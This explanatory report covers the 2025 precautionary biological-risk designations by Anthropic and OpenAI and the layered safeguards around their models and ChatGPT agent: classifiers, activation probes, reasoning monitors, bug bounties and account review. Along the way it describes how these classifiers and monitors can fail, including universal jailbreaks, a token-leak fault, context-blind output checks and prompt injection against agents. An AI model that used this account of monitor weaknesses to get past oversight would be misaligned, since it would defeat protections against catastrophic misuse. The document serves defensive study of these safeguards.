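# Precautionary high-risk designations and the safeguards placed around frontier AI agent launches

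## What Anthropic and OpenAI decided in 2025, and under which rules

Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies that build the large language models behind the Claude and ChatGPT assistants. In 2025 each of them launched models under stricter safeguards than before because it could no longer rule out that the models might help people with little training make biological weapons. Neither company had shown that its models could do this.

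In a precautionary designation, the developer treats a model as having reached a dangerous level of ability because it cannot rule this out, even though it has not demonstrated it. The stricter safeguards are mostly placed around the model and add to its own training to refuse. They include separate classifier models that scan conversations and block some answers, rules about who may hold an account, and later review of stored conversations.

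One of the launches was OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, software that browses the web, runs code and works through a series of steps after a single request. People need less skill to get a lot out of a model when they use it through an agent. People disagree about whether the safeguards make up for that, and much of the disagreement stems from what the two companies had promised to do and when.

### How a capability threshold works

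Anthropic's commitments are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's are in its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. Under both, the developer picks a harm severe enough to plan for, works out how an AI model could contribute to it, and describes the ability a model would need to make a real contribution. This description is called a capability threshold. The developer then tests new models against the threshold and must add stronger safeguards before releasing a model that reaches it.

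OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its version of 15 April 2025, covers only risks of harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI runs automated tests on every frontier model it plans to release and on any agent that substantially extends what its systems can do. It sets in advance the scores that would suggest a model has crossed a capability threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reviews the results. It can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper work such as red-teaming, in which specialists try to draw harmful behaviour out of the model. If the group finds that the model has crossed the threshold, it also judges whether the planned safeguards reduce the risk enough. OpenAI's leadership then decides, and a committee of the board oversees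 the decision. Outside experts may advise but cannot vote.

Anthropic's threshold for this kind of harm is CBRN-3, where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) sets it at the point where a model can "significantly assist" people who have only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, to acquire, make or use such weapons. A model that reaches CBRN-3 must have the protections of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). ASL-3 requires deployment safeguards that withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), since a thief could run the model with no safeguards. Earlier Claude models had run under ASL-2, which Anthropic describes as a baseline of training the model to refuse and guarding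 the weights against opportunistic thieves.

OpenAI's equivalent is the High level in its biological and chemical category. A model is High if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". A novice is "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". "Counterfactual" means compared with what the same person could have done without the model but with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. ChatGPT did not exist in 2021, so a new model's help still counts even if last year's chatbots already gave the same help. Anthropic compares in much the same way, since its ASL-3 measures target help that adds to what people can do without language models.

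The two companies' thresholds are similar enough to treat as one, despite minor differences. Anthropic's CBRN-3 covers nuclear and radiological weapons, while OpenAI keeps those in a separate research category, partly because it cannot study them properly without classified information. In practice, both companies put biology first. OpenAI uses its biological tests as the indicator for the whole category because it considers biological threats potentially more severe than chemical ones, and Anthropic's first ASL-3 classifiers covered only biological weapons.

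Neither definition sets a numerical threshold. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical reading of the April 2025 text, points out that High could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. The criticism is fair and applies equally to "significantly assist". Two careful committees could therefore see the same test results and disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold.

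OpenAI's level above High is Critical. A model is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or if, connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole production cycle of a biological threat without a human. OpenAI has committed to halting further development at that point until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's next level is ASL-4. Both companies held that their 2025 models did not reach these levels, so the argument over the 2025 launches concerns novices and known threats.

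### Proof of danger and proof of safety

A developer that is unsure whether a model is dangerous can launch it with ordinary protections until there is proof of danger, or apply stronger safeguards until there is proof that the model falls clearly short of dangerous capability. The clearest proof of danger would be an experiment in which only the novices with access to the model succeed in making a weapon. Nobody is going to run that experiment with a real pathogen, so the evidence will always be indirect. Under the stricter policy, the developer pays for classifiers and blocks some legitimate questions while it is still unsure.

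Written tests are much better at showing that a model is safe than at showing that it is dangerous. A model that cannot find the mistake in a published laboratory protocol will not be able to guide a beginner through one. But even if a model finds the mistake every time, the beginner may still get stuck, because laboratory work also takes manual skill and judgement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) acknowledges that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that doing well on them does not establish that it has.

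As models improve, developers gradually lose the low scores that let them confidently rule out high risk. A company may then be unable to rule it out even if no single result was alarming.

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had different rules for cases where it was unclear whether a model had reached a risk threshold. Anthropic's policy requires the higher protections when a model reaches a threshold, and also when Anthropic has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it. OpenAI's April 2025 framework had no such clause among the courses of action it listed for the Safety Advisory Group. It committed OpenAI to start work on safeguards when a model looked likely to cross a threshold, but left the decision about whether a model had crossed to "holistic judgment". OpenAI was therefore using its discretion when it made its precautionary designations that summer. It did not describe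 the practice in general terms until its 2026 document, which says OpenAI had made such designations "out of an abundance of caution" when it could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold.

### What testers draw out of a model, and what a product draws out for everyone

Suppose someone with no botanical training wants to know how laboratories raise a rare orchid from seed, and why the attempts so often fail. A chat model without tools answers fluently from memory, perhaps with mistakes. To learn more, the person has to think of the right follow-up questions, find the papers, decide which to trust and fit the methods together. An agent given the same question runs the searches, opens the papers, discards the irrelevant ones, maybe writes a short script to compare the success rates, and returns a report with links. Both systems may use the same model, but the agent's user gets more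 of what it can do.

Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do. Testers do it with careful prompts, tools, extra training and repeated attempts. Default elicitation is the part of that work a product does for every user, skilled or not, through built-in browsing, other tools and the ability to work through many steps. In the orchid example, the agent supplies the research skill that the chat user would have needed.

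Novice uplift is the difference AI makes to a non-expert's results. If a novice does no better with the agent than with an ordinary search engine, the uplift is zero, however impressive the resulting report looks. A model's quiz score doesn't measure uplift because it doesn't compare a novice's results with and without the model.

When asked about a dangerous pathogen, a released model will usually refuse, so testing it measures its refusal training and reveals little about its knowledge. Developers therefore also test a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training or filters. Under its framework, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, at the highest settings and with the best available scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps), to approximate what a determined attacker could extract. OpenAI treats the result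 as a lower bound because someone may find a better way of working with the model after release.

If testers have already given a model good tools, a new agent product may not raise the highest ability they can measure. But it can still raise what an ordinary person gets from the model on a first attempt, and both companies wrote their thresholds around roughly that kind of person.

### February to June: near the line, then over it

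In the first of the year's decisions, OpenAI rated deep research below its high-risk threshold. Deep research is a product that searches the web at length and writes reports, and it ran on an early version of the o3 model. In the system card, or safety report, published in February 2025, OpenAI rated it Medium for chemical and biological risk because it could help experts plan the reproduction of a known biological threat. OpenAI also wrote there that several tests showed its models to be "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, and that it expected them to cross the high-risk threshold in the near future.

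OpenAI's original framework had four risk levels and allowed release only if a model scored Medium or below with its safeguards in place. The April revision dropped the two lower levels and kept High and Critical. In that revision, OpenAI still maintained that even without safeguards, its most advanced models were not capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology.

Anthropic acted first, releasing Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 on 22 May 2025 and placing only Opus 4 under ASL-3. It had judged its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold for ASL-2, but had seen some improvement on tests related to biological weapons. Anthropic says that after launching Sonnet 3.7, it decided to put enhanced protections on its next most advanced model even if it had not yet established that they were necessary. It wanted to have the protections ready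 before it needed them and to begin finding their faults.

The test results for Opus 4 also suggested that it might need ASL-3. The model did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the weapons-related proxy tasks, and some of the outside red-teamers reported that it behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3. It was still working on the question at launch, and it kept open the option of returning to ASL-2 if it found that the model did not need ASL-3.

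Anthropic did not apply the stricter label to Sonnet 4. That model had also improved on Sonnet 3.7, but by less than Opus 4 had, and Anthropic judged that it did not approach the level of concern. The differences Anthropic listed included Opus 4's stronger results on tasks about acquiring viruses, its more worrying behaviour in sessions with experts, and its better use of tools and multi-step work, which agent products rely on. Anthropic applied "could not rule out" to Opus 4 but not to Sonnet 4, released the same day, which suggests that it was not simply attaching the stricter label to every new model.

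Anthropic presented its decision to apply the higher protections to Opus 4 as erring on the side of caution, which its policy allows. But by Anthropic's own account, the policy requires those protections for any model that it has not shown to be sufficiently far below the threshold. Although Anthropic had decided on the protections voluntarily and early, it still had not settled whether Opus 4 met that standard by launch day, so the policy seems to have required them by then.

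OpenAI followed on 18 June with a warning, in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), that it expected upcoming models to reach High, although o3 remained below that level. It said early versions of the new protections were already running on o3 and other current models, and that this trial had helped it improve them. It acknowledged that its measurements cannot predict misuse with certainty and rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon. It argued for acting anyway because it considered it unacceptable to wait for an attack before choosing the safeguards.

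Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) covered the announcement alongside Anthropic's decision from the previous month. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Axios that the company expected "some of the successors" of o3 to reach the High level. He also said, according to Fortune (2025), that AI was not yet creating entirely new biological threats. OpenAI's concern was about novices and known threats, which matches the definition of High.

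### ChatGPT agent and the argument that small gains add up

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025. It combined the extended research of the deep research product with a remote web browser that the model could operate, a terminal for running code, and connections to a user's files and applications. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company still treated the launch as High and activated the safeguards for that level.

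OpenAI explained that its previous models had already been on the cusp of crossing the threshold, and this one was a little better. It believed that recent gains, though each might look minor, could together carry a model over it.

In a hypothetical example, the dangerous level is 50 and the current model scores 44. Each of the next five releases adds two points, a gain small enough to be mistaken for noise. A committee that compares each release only with the previous one will report "no significant change" five times, even though the fifth model scores 54. Any company that releases models often and measures them imprecisely can make this mistake, and OpenAI was doing both.

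The argument is a sound warning against comparing each model only with the last one, but it does not help locate the threshold. OpenAI did not explain why the step from o3 to ChatGPT agent should count as crossing it, rather than the step before or after, and the same reasoning would have supported calling o3 High. The case for starting with ChatGPT agent is practical, since a precaution has to begin with some model, OpenAI had already rehearsed the safeguards on o3, and a product with a browser and a terminal was a sensible choice.

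The results of the written tests would not have required the decision. OpenAI ran four sets of questions, using helpful-only versions of the model where refusals would have interfered with the testing.

| Written test | What it covers | ChatGPT agent compared with earlier models | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | Sensitive information across five stages of making a biological threat | Above 20% at every stage, as was o3 with browsing | None given |
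| Virology troubleshooting | 350 unpublished questions with images | No higher than earlier models | All models, including the older GPT-4o, beat the human average of 40% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 questions on errors planted in published protocols | Highest score of the models tested | All models fell short of the median expert (42%) and the expert consensus (54%) |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Multiple-choice questions on what people normally learn only in the laboratory or from colleagues | Some benefit from browsing | All models beat the 80th-percentile PhD score (63%); none beat the expert consensus (80%) |

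OpenAI reported ChatGPT agent ahead of o3 only on ProtocolQA, where the agent still scored below the median of 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience. On the tacit knowledge questions, o3 was still OpenAI's best performer in August. Judging by these four tests alone, ChatGPT agent was about as capable as o3 and slightly better at finding errors in protocols.

That evidence deserves limited weight because tests designed to exclude lookups measure little of an agent's ability to find scattered information, which is a large part of what it does for its user. Browsing spoils many tests by letting a model look up the answer without doing the reasoning. OpenAI calls this contamination and tries to remove it, which is the right procedure for measuring reasoning. Doing so had lowered its ProtocolQA score for o3 with browsing from the 43% reported in an earlier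 card. Other evidence in the agent's card addressed information-gathering more directly, including an outside assessment by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, which found the agent ahead of o3 on tasks that depend on gathering and analysing many sources.

### August: GPT-5 and a different reason

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which sends easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a slower reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI treated the reasoning model as High. The opening of the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) repeats, almost word for word, the July statement that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model met the threshold but was taking a precautionary approach. Later in the card, OpenAI gives a different explanation, writing that the model "remains on the cusp" of the threshold and that it was applying the designation mainly to prepare the organisation for later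 updates that might be more capable.

The results fit that description. OpenAI had built a new test, TroubleshootingBench, with three questions on each of 52 protocols that scientists had used in their own laboratories and that could not be found online. The reasoning model scored highest on it, one percentage point ahead of o3, but scored below ChatGPT agent on ProtocolQA. SecureBio tested the helpful-only version and found it broadly similar to o3.

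By August, OpenAI was treating a model as High even though it performed about as well in biology as one the company had placed below High in June. That policy is defensible, since running safeguards early lets a company learn whether they work, but it means the 2025 designation reflected a policy choice as well as measured capability. OpenAI did not present the designation as evidence that these models could help novices make weapons, and the phrase "no definitive evidence" leaves open whether they could.

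Other developers had models of similar ability. Google DeepMind's August 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think put the model at an early-warning level for CBRN uplift. On the text-only version of a virology test, SecureBio scored xAI's Grok 4 at 45.8% and OpenAI's o3 at 44.8%, a gap well within the margin of error. Under its framework, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High model without comparable ones. It would have to announce the change, judge that the change did not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

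### The two frameworks by late 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy behind the Opus 4 decision with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers helping people with basic technical backgrounds pursue known kinds of weapon, so it carries over the concern behind CBRN-3. CB-2 covers novel weapons.

OpenAI's definitions have lasted longer. In its Frontier Governance Framework, written to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union, the second and third CBRN tiers repeat the 2025 wording of High and Critical, and OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach. In August 2026 OpenAI applied the precautionary reasoning of 2025 to cybersecurity, announcing that it could not rule out Critical capability in a model named Astra. A few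 weeks later, after further tests, it stated in *Path to Astra* (1 September) that the model met the threshold.

Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, but the Astra designation two weeks later still rested on the April 2025 version. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, OpenAI said it was working on a framework for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a risk is acceptable. It said it wanted this kind of documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continued. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use, and another before public release. The Safety Advisory Group may still review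 these decisions, under the oversight of a board committee.

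## How the safeguards around the model work

Both companies designed their safeguards with a persistent user in mind. After consulting biosecurity specialists, each concluded that a novice trying to make a biological weapon would need a model's help for weeks or months. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), such a person would have to ask dozens of questions.

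A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. One that works on a single question would not help this person much. A universal jailbreak works on most questions in a field and makes a guarded model behave almost like an unguarded one, so both companies concentrate on preventing this kind. Anthropic says it did not aim to block single, widely available facts, although its classifiers often do.

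### OpenAI's three classes of biological content

OpenAI first worked with outside experts to map how an attacker might obtain a known pathogen and turn it into a weapon. It marked the steps where failure would stop or badly delay most attackers and where an AI model could help most. It also decided to guard against the model helping experts who work with known threats. The definition of High does not cover experts, but OpenAI's advisers had raised the scenario as a concern.

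From this work OpenAI drew up a taxonomy of biological content, with three main classes:

- Biological weaponization is help that OpenAI associates with real weapons programmes and that hardly anyone could need for a legitimate purpose. One example is help in evading the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on their orders.
- High-risk dual-use biology is any help that gives someone a meaningful boost in designing, modifying, growing, stabilising or deploying a biological agent that can replicate itself.
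- Low-risk dual-use biology is general explanation that would not directly equip anyone to do laboratory work or obtain materials.

The high-risk dual-use class causes most of the friction with honest users. OpenAI includes work on vaccines and medicines in this class because the same instructions could help someone make a weapon, so a vaccine researcher's request for a protocol is classified the same way as an attacker's request for it.

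OpenAI uses the taxonomy to train the model, label content during conversations, and select accounts for human review.

### One request through ChatGPT agent

Suppose a student asks ChatGPT agent to research how live vaccines work and write a two-page summary with references. OpenAI has trained the model to refuse every request for weaponization help and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics, though it may still discuss those topics in general terms. A summary of how live vaccines work is low-risk, so the model writes it.

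OpenAI supplements that training with two models that check the content. The first, a small, fast topical classifier, checks whether the content relates to biology. If the student had asked for hotel prices, the check would end there. Vaccines are biology, so the system passes the content to a reasoning monitor, a slower model that works through the problem before determining which class of the taxonomy the content belongs to, if any, and whether the user may see it.

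The topical classifier can be over-inclusive because a false alarm at that stage uses some of OpenAI's computation but doesn't affect the student. OpenAI set the classifier's cut-off to catch at least 95% of biology-related content. The reasoning monitor needs to be more accurate because its mistakes reach the user, either as a blocked answer or as a dangerous one.

In each turn of the conversation, the two models scan the student's message, the agent's calls to external tools and the final output. An agent may make many tool calls before it writes anything for the user, so there is more to check than in a chat without tools, which has only a question and an answer. OpenAI does not specify whether the scans of tool calls cover everything the tools return.

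If the student also asks for a step-by-step laboratory protocol for growing the vaccine strain, the model should decline. If it gives the protocol anyway, the reasoning monitor should label the text high-risk dual-use and block it, even though the student means no harm. OpenAI accepts that its safeguards will sometimes prevent safe uses of the product.

OpenAI acknowledges that users could sometimes briefly see disallowed information in the live display of the agent's steps, or in a summary of its reasoning, before the system blocks the final answer. It considers these fragments unlikely to be detailed enough to cause harm.

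These checks run on all of the agent's traffic. Three weeks after the agent launched, OpenAI applied the same taxonomy and pair of monitors to all traffic on gpt-5-thinking and its smaller version, gpt-5-thinking-mini.

OpenAI also has a procedure for attacks that get past the safeguards. It looks for them on social media, in its own traffic and through a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting faults. Researchers join the bounty by invitation or application and try to complete a multi-step "ladder" with a single jailbreak strategy. When a report comes in, a response team may check that the attack is reproducible and that the monitors missed it, then patch the monitors and decide whether the model needs retraining.

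### How Anthropic builds its classifiers

Anthropic's real-time classifiers come from a method published in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) four months before the launch of Opus 4. Training a classifier takes many labelled examples, which the method generates from a set of written rules called a constitution.

For Opus 4, Anthropic defined three kinds of use: prohibited uses, uses that may be acceptable but bear on its threat scenarios, and clearly fine uses. In a chemistry example, Sharma and colleagues classify explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications as permitted, and acquiring restricted chemicals as forbidden. They found the rules describing permitted uses essential for limiting needless refusals, presumably because a classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry may learn to flag all chemistry.

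A helpful-only model then writes questions across all the categories and answers them, and another model filters out accidental refusals. Software translates and rewords the examples so the classifier learns to recognise the same content in many forms. The researchers add machine-generated attack attempts and a pool of harmless questions from contractors. To cover a new threat, they edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifier.

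The finished system has two classifiers, both of them language models. The input classifier reads the user's prompt. The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it and produces a new score after every token, a token being a word or part of a word. During training it sees only the opening of each text and has to predict whether the whole text is harmful. If *s*(*t*) is its score after token *t* and *c* is the cut-off, the system stops the answer at the first token for which

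*s*(*t*) > *c*

The highest score at any point therefore determines what happens to the whole answer. A harmless answer is cut off if its score falsely spikes even once.

If the vaccine student sent Claude the same two requests under this system, the input classifier would probably let the general question through. It might block the request for a protocol. If it didn't, Claude could begin to answer, and the output classifier's score should rise as the text turned into laboratory instructions, until the system cut the answer off. The student would keep whatever had already appeared, so even a delay of a few words matters. During testing, Sharma and colleagues traced one apparent universal jailbreak to a software fault that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

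### What the first classifiers cost, and why Anthropic began with biology

The figures from the 2025 paper describe two different systems, and people can easily run them together. Human testers spent more than 3,000 estimated hours attacking a prototype that refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. Nobody could have sold that as a product. The researchers then built a cheaper version that covered only chemical weapons and tested it with automated attacks. Its results were:

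- The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 86%, with refusal training alone, to under 5%.
- Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, which is about 19 extra refusals.
- Running the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of computation.

Sharma and colleagues had therefore shown that one system could withstand thousands of hours of attacks by skilled people and that another had low enough overhead to use, but they had not shown that a single system had both properties.

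When Anthropic launched Opus 4, it gave no reason for starting with biological weapons alone, though it said it was considering extending the safeguards to some other CBRN threats. One likely reason is that the experts it names in connection with its threat scenarios had extensive biosecurity experience.

Classifiers also seem to refuse more harmless conversations when their rules cover more topics. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved method to rules covering the whole CBRN field, the classifiers refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. This figure is a total and the 0.38 points for chemistry is an increase, so the two are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest a real difference.

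### Finding and repairing what the classifiers miss

A real-time classifier has to keep up with the model's writing, which limits how large and slow it can be. Anthropic's offline monitoring doesn't have this limit, so it can run more powerful classifiers over stored conversations, as far as the company's privacy and data-retention rules allow, and it catches things the real-time classifiers missed. It cannot stop an answer that the user has already read, but Anthropic uses it to learn how often attacks succeed and how often the classifiers block harmless questions, and to collect examples for retraining.

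Anthropic also pays threat-intelligence firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked API keys, the credentials that give software access to a model. Leaked keys are especially worrying when they belong to customers with exemptions from the classifiers, since a thief could use one to reach a less restricted model.

Anthropic's bug bounty pays between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, and more for one that works on more questions and gets better answers. Anthropic estimates that the top payment comes to $520 an hour if the work takes a skilled person about 50 hours. A bounty only works if it compares well with what other buyers would pay, so Anthropic's threat-intelligence work includes looking for jailbreaks on sale. Anthropic also planned to run its offline monitoring on bounty participants' conversations to find out whether the monitoring would have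 detected them.

Once Anthropic knows of an attack, it can use a language model to write many variations and then train a new classifier on them. Training takes 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation another one to two hours, though deploying the new classifier can take days. Anthropic expects to make many such repairs within one to ten days.

In a trial on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming, retraining on the first half cut the success rate of attacks in the second half from 11% to 0.53%. It also raised the false alarm rate on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thinks training on more examples of harmless biology would probably reduce these false alarms. Until it adds them, each round of quick retraining could make the product slightly less useful to biologists.

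### The cheaper, staged classifiers of 2026

Some weaknesses need a new design, and Anthropic allows weeks or months for those. Further testing of the 2025 system exposed one such weakness. The output classifier read answers without the questions that prompted them, and some answers look harmless unless they are read with the question.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore replaced the input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which assesses the answer together with the question. It was harder to get past but took 50% more computation. To reduce the computation, they used a small classifier to check all traffic and pass about 10% of it to a larger one. A flag from the small classifier leads to this second check instead of a refusal, so its threshold for flagging can be low.

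Their final version replaces the small classifier with a probe. A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, to produce each token. The probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers and converts it into a score for how harmful the exchange looks. Since the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it takes about 377,000 operations per token for Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

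The probe is trained with its score averaged over 16 neighbouring tokens, so a false spike on one token is much less likely to get a harmless answer flagged.

When the probe's score is high enough, the system calls in the exchange classifier and combines the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, and that the pair did better than either alone.

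The final version ran in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, scoring live conversations without changing what users saw. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier.

| Design | Computation (2025-style pair = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier for everything | 150 | 0.038% |
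| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final version uses about a fortieth as much computation as the single exchange classifier. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, a summary for general readers, puts the added computation at roughly 1% if the system ran on Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 classifiers.

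Anthropic reports that refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% figure comes from the chemistry classifiers in the 2025 paper. The older design that Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt for their own comparison refused only 0.073%, and two of the designs that used more compute refused less than the final one. Most of the improvement in refusals therefore came before the probe was added, and the probe mainly made the system use much less compute.

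OpenAI and Anthropic both now use a check that takes little compute to decide when to run one that takes more. OpenAI's topical classifier detects biology, so a microbiologist's questions should go to the reasoning monitor nearly every time, whereas Anthropic's probe detects signs of harm and should not escalate most of those questions. Even so, Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so scientists' requests will probably still go to the second check more often than other users' requests.

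### Accounts, exemptions and the model's weights

Besides checking individual pieces of content, OpenAI takes action against users' accounts. It scans conversations with the agent for signs that someone is trying to make a biological threat, and passes suspicious accounts to human reviewers, including specialists in biological threats. It can ban the user, look for the same person returning under other accounts and, in extreme cases, notify the police. OpenAI and Anthropic also make exceptions for people with a legitimate need. At the agent's launch, OpenAI was building a trusted access programme for vetted customers in fields such as biodefence and the life sciences, who would get detailed answers on dual-use biology but not on weaponization. Anthropic vets organisations by hand, checking that they are genuine, have adequate security and have kept to its usage policy. It then exempts them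 from certain classifier actions, but continues to monitor them and can switch the classifiers back on. These procedures do not establish how well either company can tell dangerous users from honest ones.

Both companies also guard their models' weights against theft. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights and requires a second person to approve each employee's access. OpenAI restricts access, controls outgoing data and monitors for theft.

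### The agent's other limits

ChatGPT agent launched with further restrictions on what it could do, most of which OpenAI built for reasons other than preventing weapons misuse. Its main worry was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or other content, hoping the agent will obey them instead of its user. An agent with access to the user's email and files could then leak private data or act against the user's wishes.

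OpenAI imposed two of the restrictions solely to prevent this kind of hijacking. It limited the terminal's network access to downloading images, certain datasets (official government ones, for example) and related information. It also switched off ChatGPT's memory so that hidden instructions could not extract stored information about the user.

The agent asks the user to confirm before it takes an action with outside effects, such as buying something or sending an email. The user can then catch the agent's own mistakes, such as choosing the wrong product, as well as actions caused by a malicious page hijacking the agent. Confirmations don't protect against users with bad intentions, because they will approve the harmful action.

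To limit deliberate misuse, OpenAI trained the agent to refuse some tasks that a chat model could hardly carry out, such as gambling, buying regulated goods and transferring money between accounts. It also blocked the agent from certain sites linked to harmful or illegal activity, and used automated and human review to catch people who broke its rules.

OpenAI lists "Watch mode" as a defence against all three risks. When the agent is working on a sensitive site, such as a bank or an email account, it pauses if the user becomes inactive or leaves the conversation. This clearly helps against hijacking and mistakes, since somebody is there to notice them. It is less clear how much it helps against deliberate misuse, because the person watching is the one misusing the agent. At most, it stops that person from leaving the agent to work unattended on such sites.

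OpenAI said at launch that it might revisit Watch mode, the terminal restrictions and the memory setting. Against biological misuse, the agent therefore depended mainly on its refusal training, the two monitors and account review, protections that OpenAI also gave GPT-5.

The table sets out the layers at both companies, including Anthropic's staged design of 2026.

| Layer | What it reads | When it acts | What it can do |
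|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training (both) | The conversation | While the model works | Decline, or answer only in general terms |
| Topical classifier (OpenAI) | User messages, tool calls, final output | Several times in each turn | Send biology content to the reasoning monitor |
| Reasoning monitor (OpenAI) | Content that the topical classifier passes on | Several times in each turn | Assign a class from the taxonomy and block |
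| Input classifier (Anthropic, 2025) | The user's prompt | When the prompt arrives | Block the request |
| Output classifier (Anthropic, 2025) | The answer so far | At every token | Stop the answer partway |
| Probe (Anthropic, 2026) | The model's activations | Throughout the answer | Call in the exchange classifier |
| Exchange classifier (Anthropic, 2026) | Question and answer together | When the probe's score is high | Block, on a score combined with the probe's |
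| Offline monitoring (Anthropic) | Stored conversations | After the event | Reveal successful attacks and supply training examples |
| Bug bounty and outside monitoring (both) | Researchers' reports and public posts; for Anthropic, also black markets | After the discovery of an attack | Prompt a repair or retraining |
| Account-level enforcement (OpenAI) | A user's conversations | After suspicious behaviour | Ban the user or notify the police |
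| Vetted exemptions (both) | The customer's identity, security and intended use or record | Before access, with checks during use | Relax some restrictions |
| Confirmations and Watch mode (OpenAI's agent) | The agent's next action; the user's presence | Before actions with outside effects; on sensitive sites | Pause the agent |
| Terminal and website restrictions (OpenAI's agent) | Network requests and web addresses | When the agent tries to connect | Prevent the connection |

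## The developers' case that the safeguards are sufficient

Anthropic and OpenAI both accept that some attacks will get past these layers, and each has published an argument that the layers are good enough anyway. The two arguments share most of their premises:

1. A novice would need dozens of answers from the model, over weeks or months, to make a biological weapon.
2. To get that many answers from a guarded model, the novice would need a universal jailbreak that leaves the answers detailed and correct.
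3. Such jailbreaks are hard to find.
4. When one does appear, the company notices it and repairs the weakness quickly.
5. The company catches users who keep trying.

The companies conclude that a novice is unlikely to get enough help to succeed. OpenAI relies more on catching users who misuse its models, and the prospect of a ban is among its main reasons for thinking the risk is low. Anthropic's 2025 argument is mostly about finding and fixing jailbreaks. Both companies' evidence that jailbreaks are rare and can be fixed comes largely from red-teaming, in which testers did find a few attacks that worked.

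### Why the length of the project matters

Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks that also preserve the model's abilities. A novice who needs forty answers and has to spend a day finding a new trick for each one would take more than a month, and each attempt would give the company another chance to spot the user. If one trick worked on every question, the novice could get the other thirty-nine answers with almost no extra work. Whether the trick preserves the model's abilities also matters, because some tricks get an answer past the classifiers but leave it vague or wrong.

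Anthropic's advisers on this premise included SecureBio and the consultancy Deloitte. OpenAI based its estimate on a simulated project involving a known respiratory virus, for which it catalogued dozens of techniques an attacker might use. Neither company has published the details, which would help an attacker. Withholding them is sensible, but it means outsiders have to take the most important premise largely on trust.

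Anthropic admits to a serious doubt about this premise, because a novice might get a good plan from the model in a short exchange and then carry it out over months with no further help. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it was "not in a position to have a confident view" on how likely this was, and it "provisionally excluded" such threats from its main analysis. It reasoned that anyone with months to spend is far more likely to benefit from sustained advice than from one short conversation. That is probably true, but a short conversation could still provide enough help.

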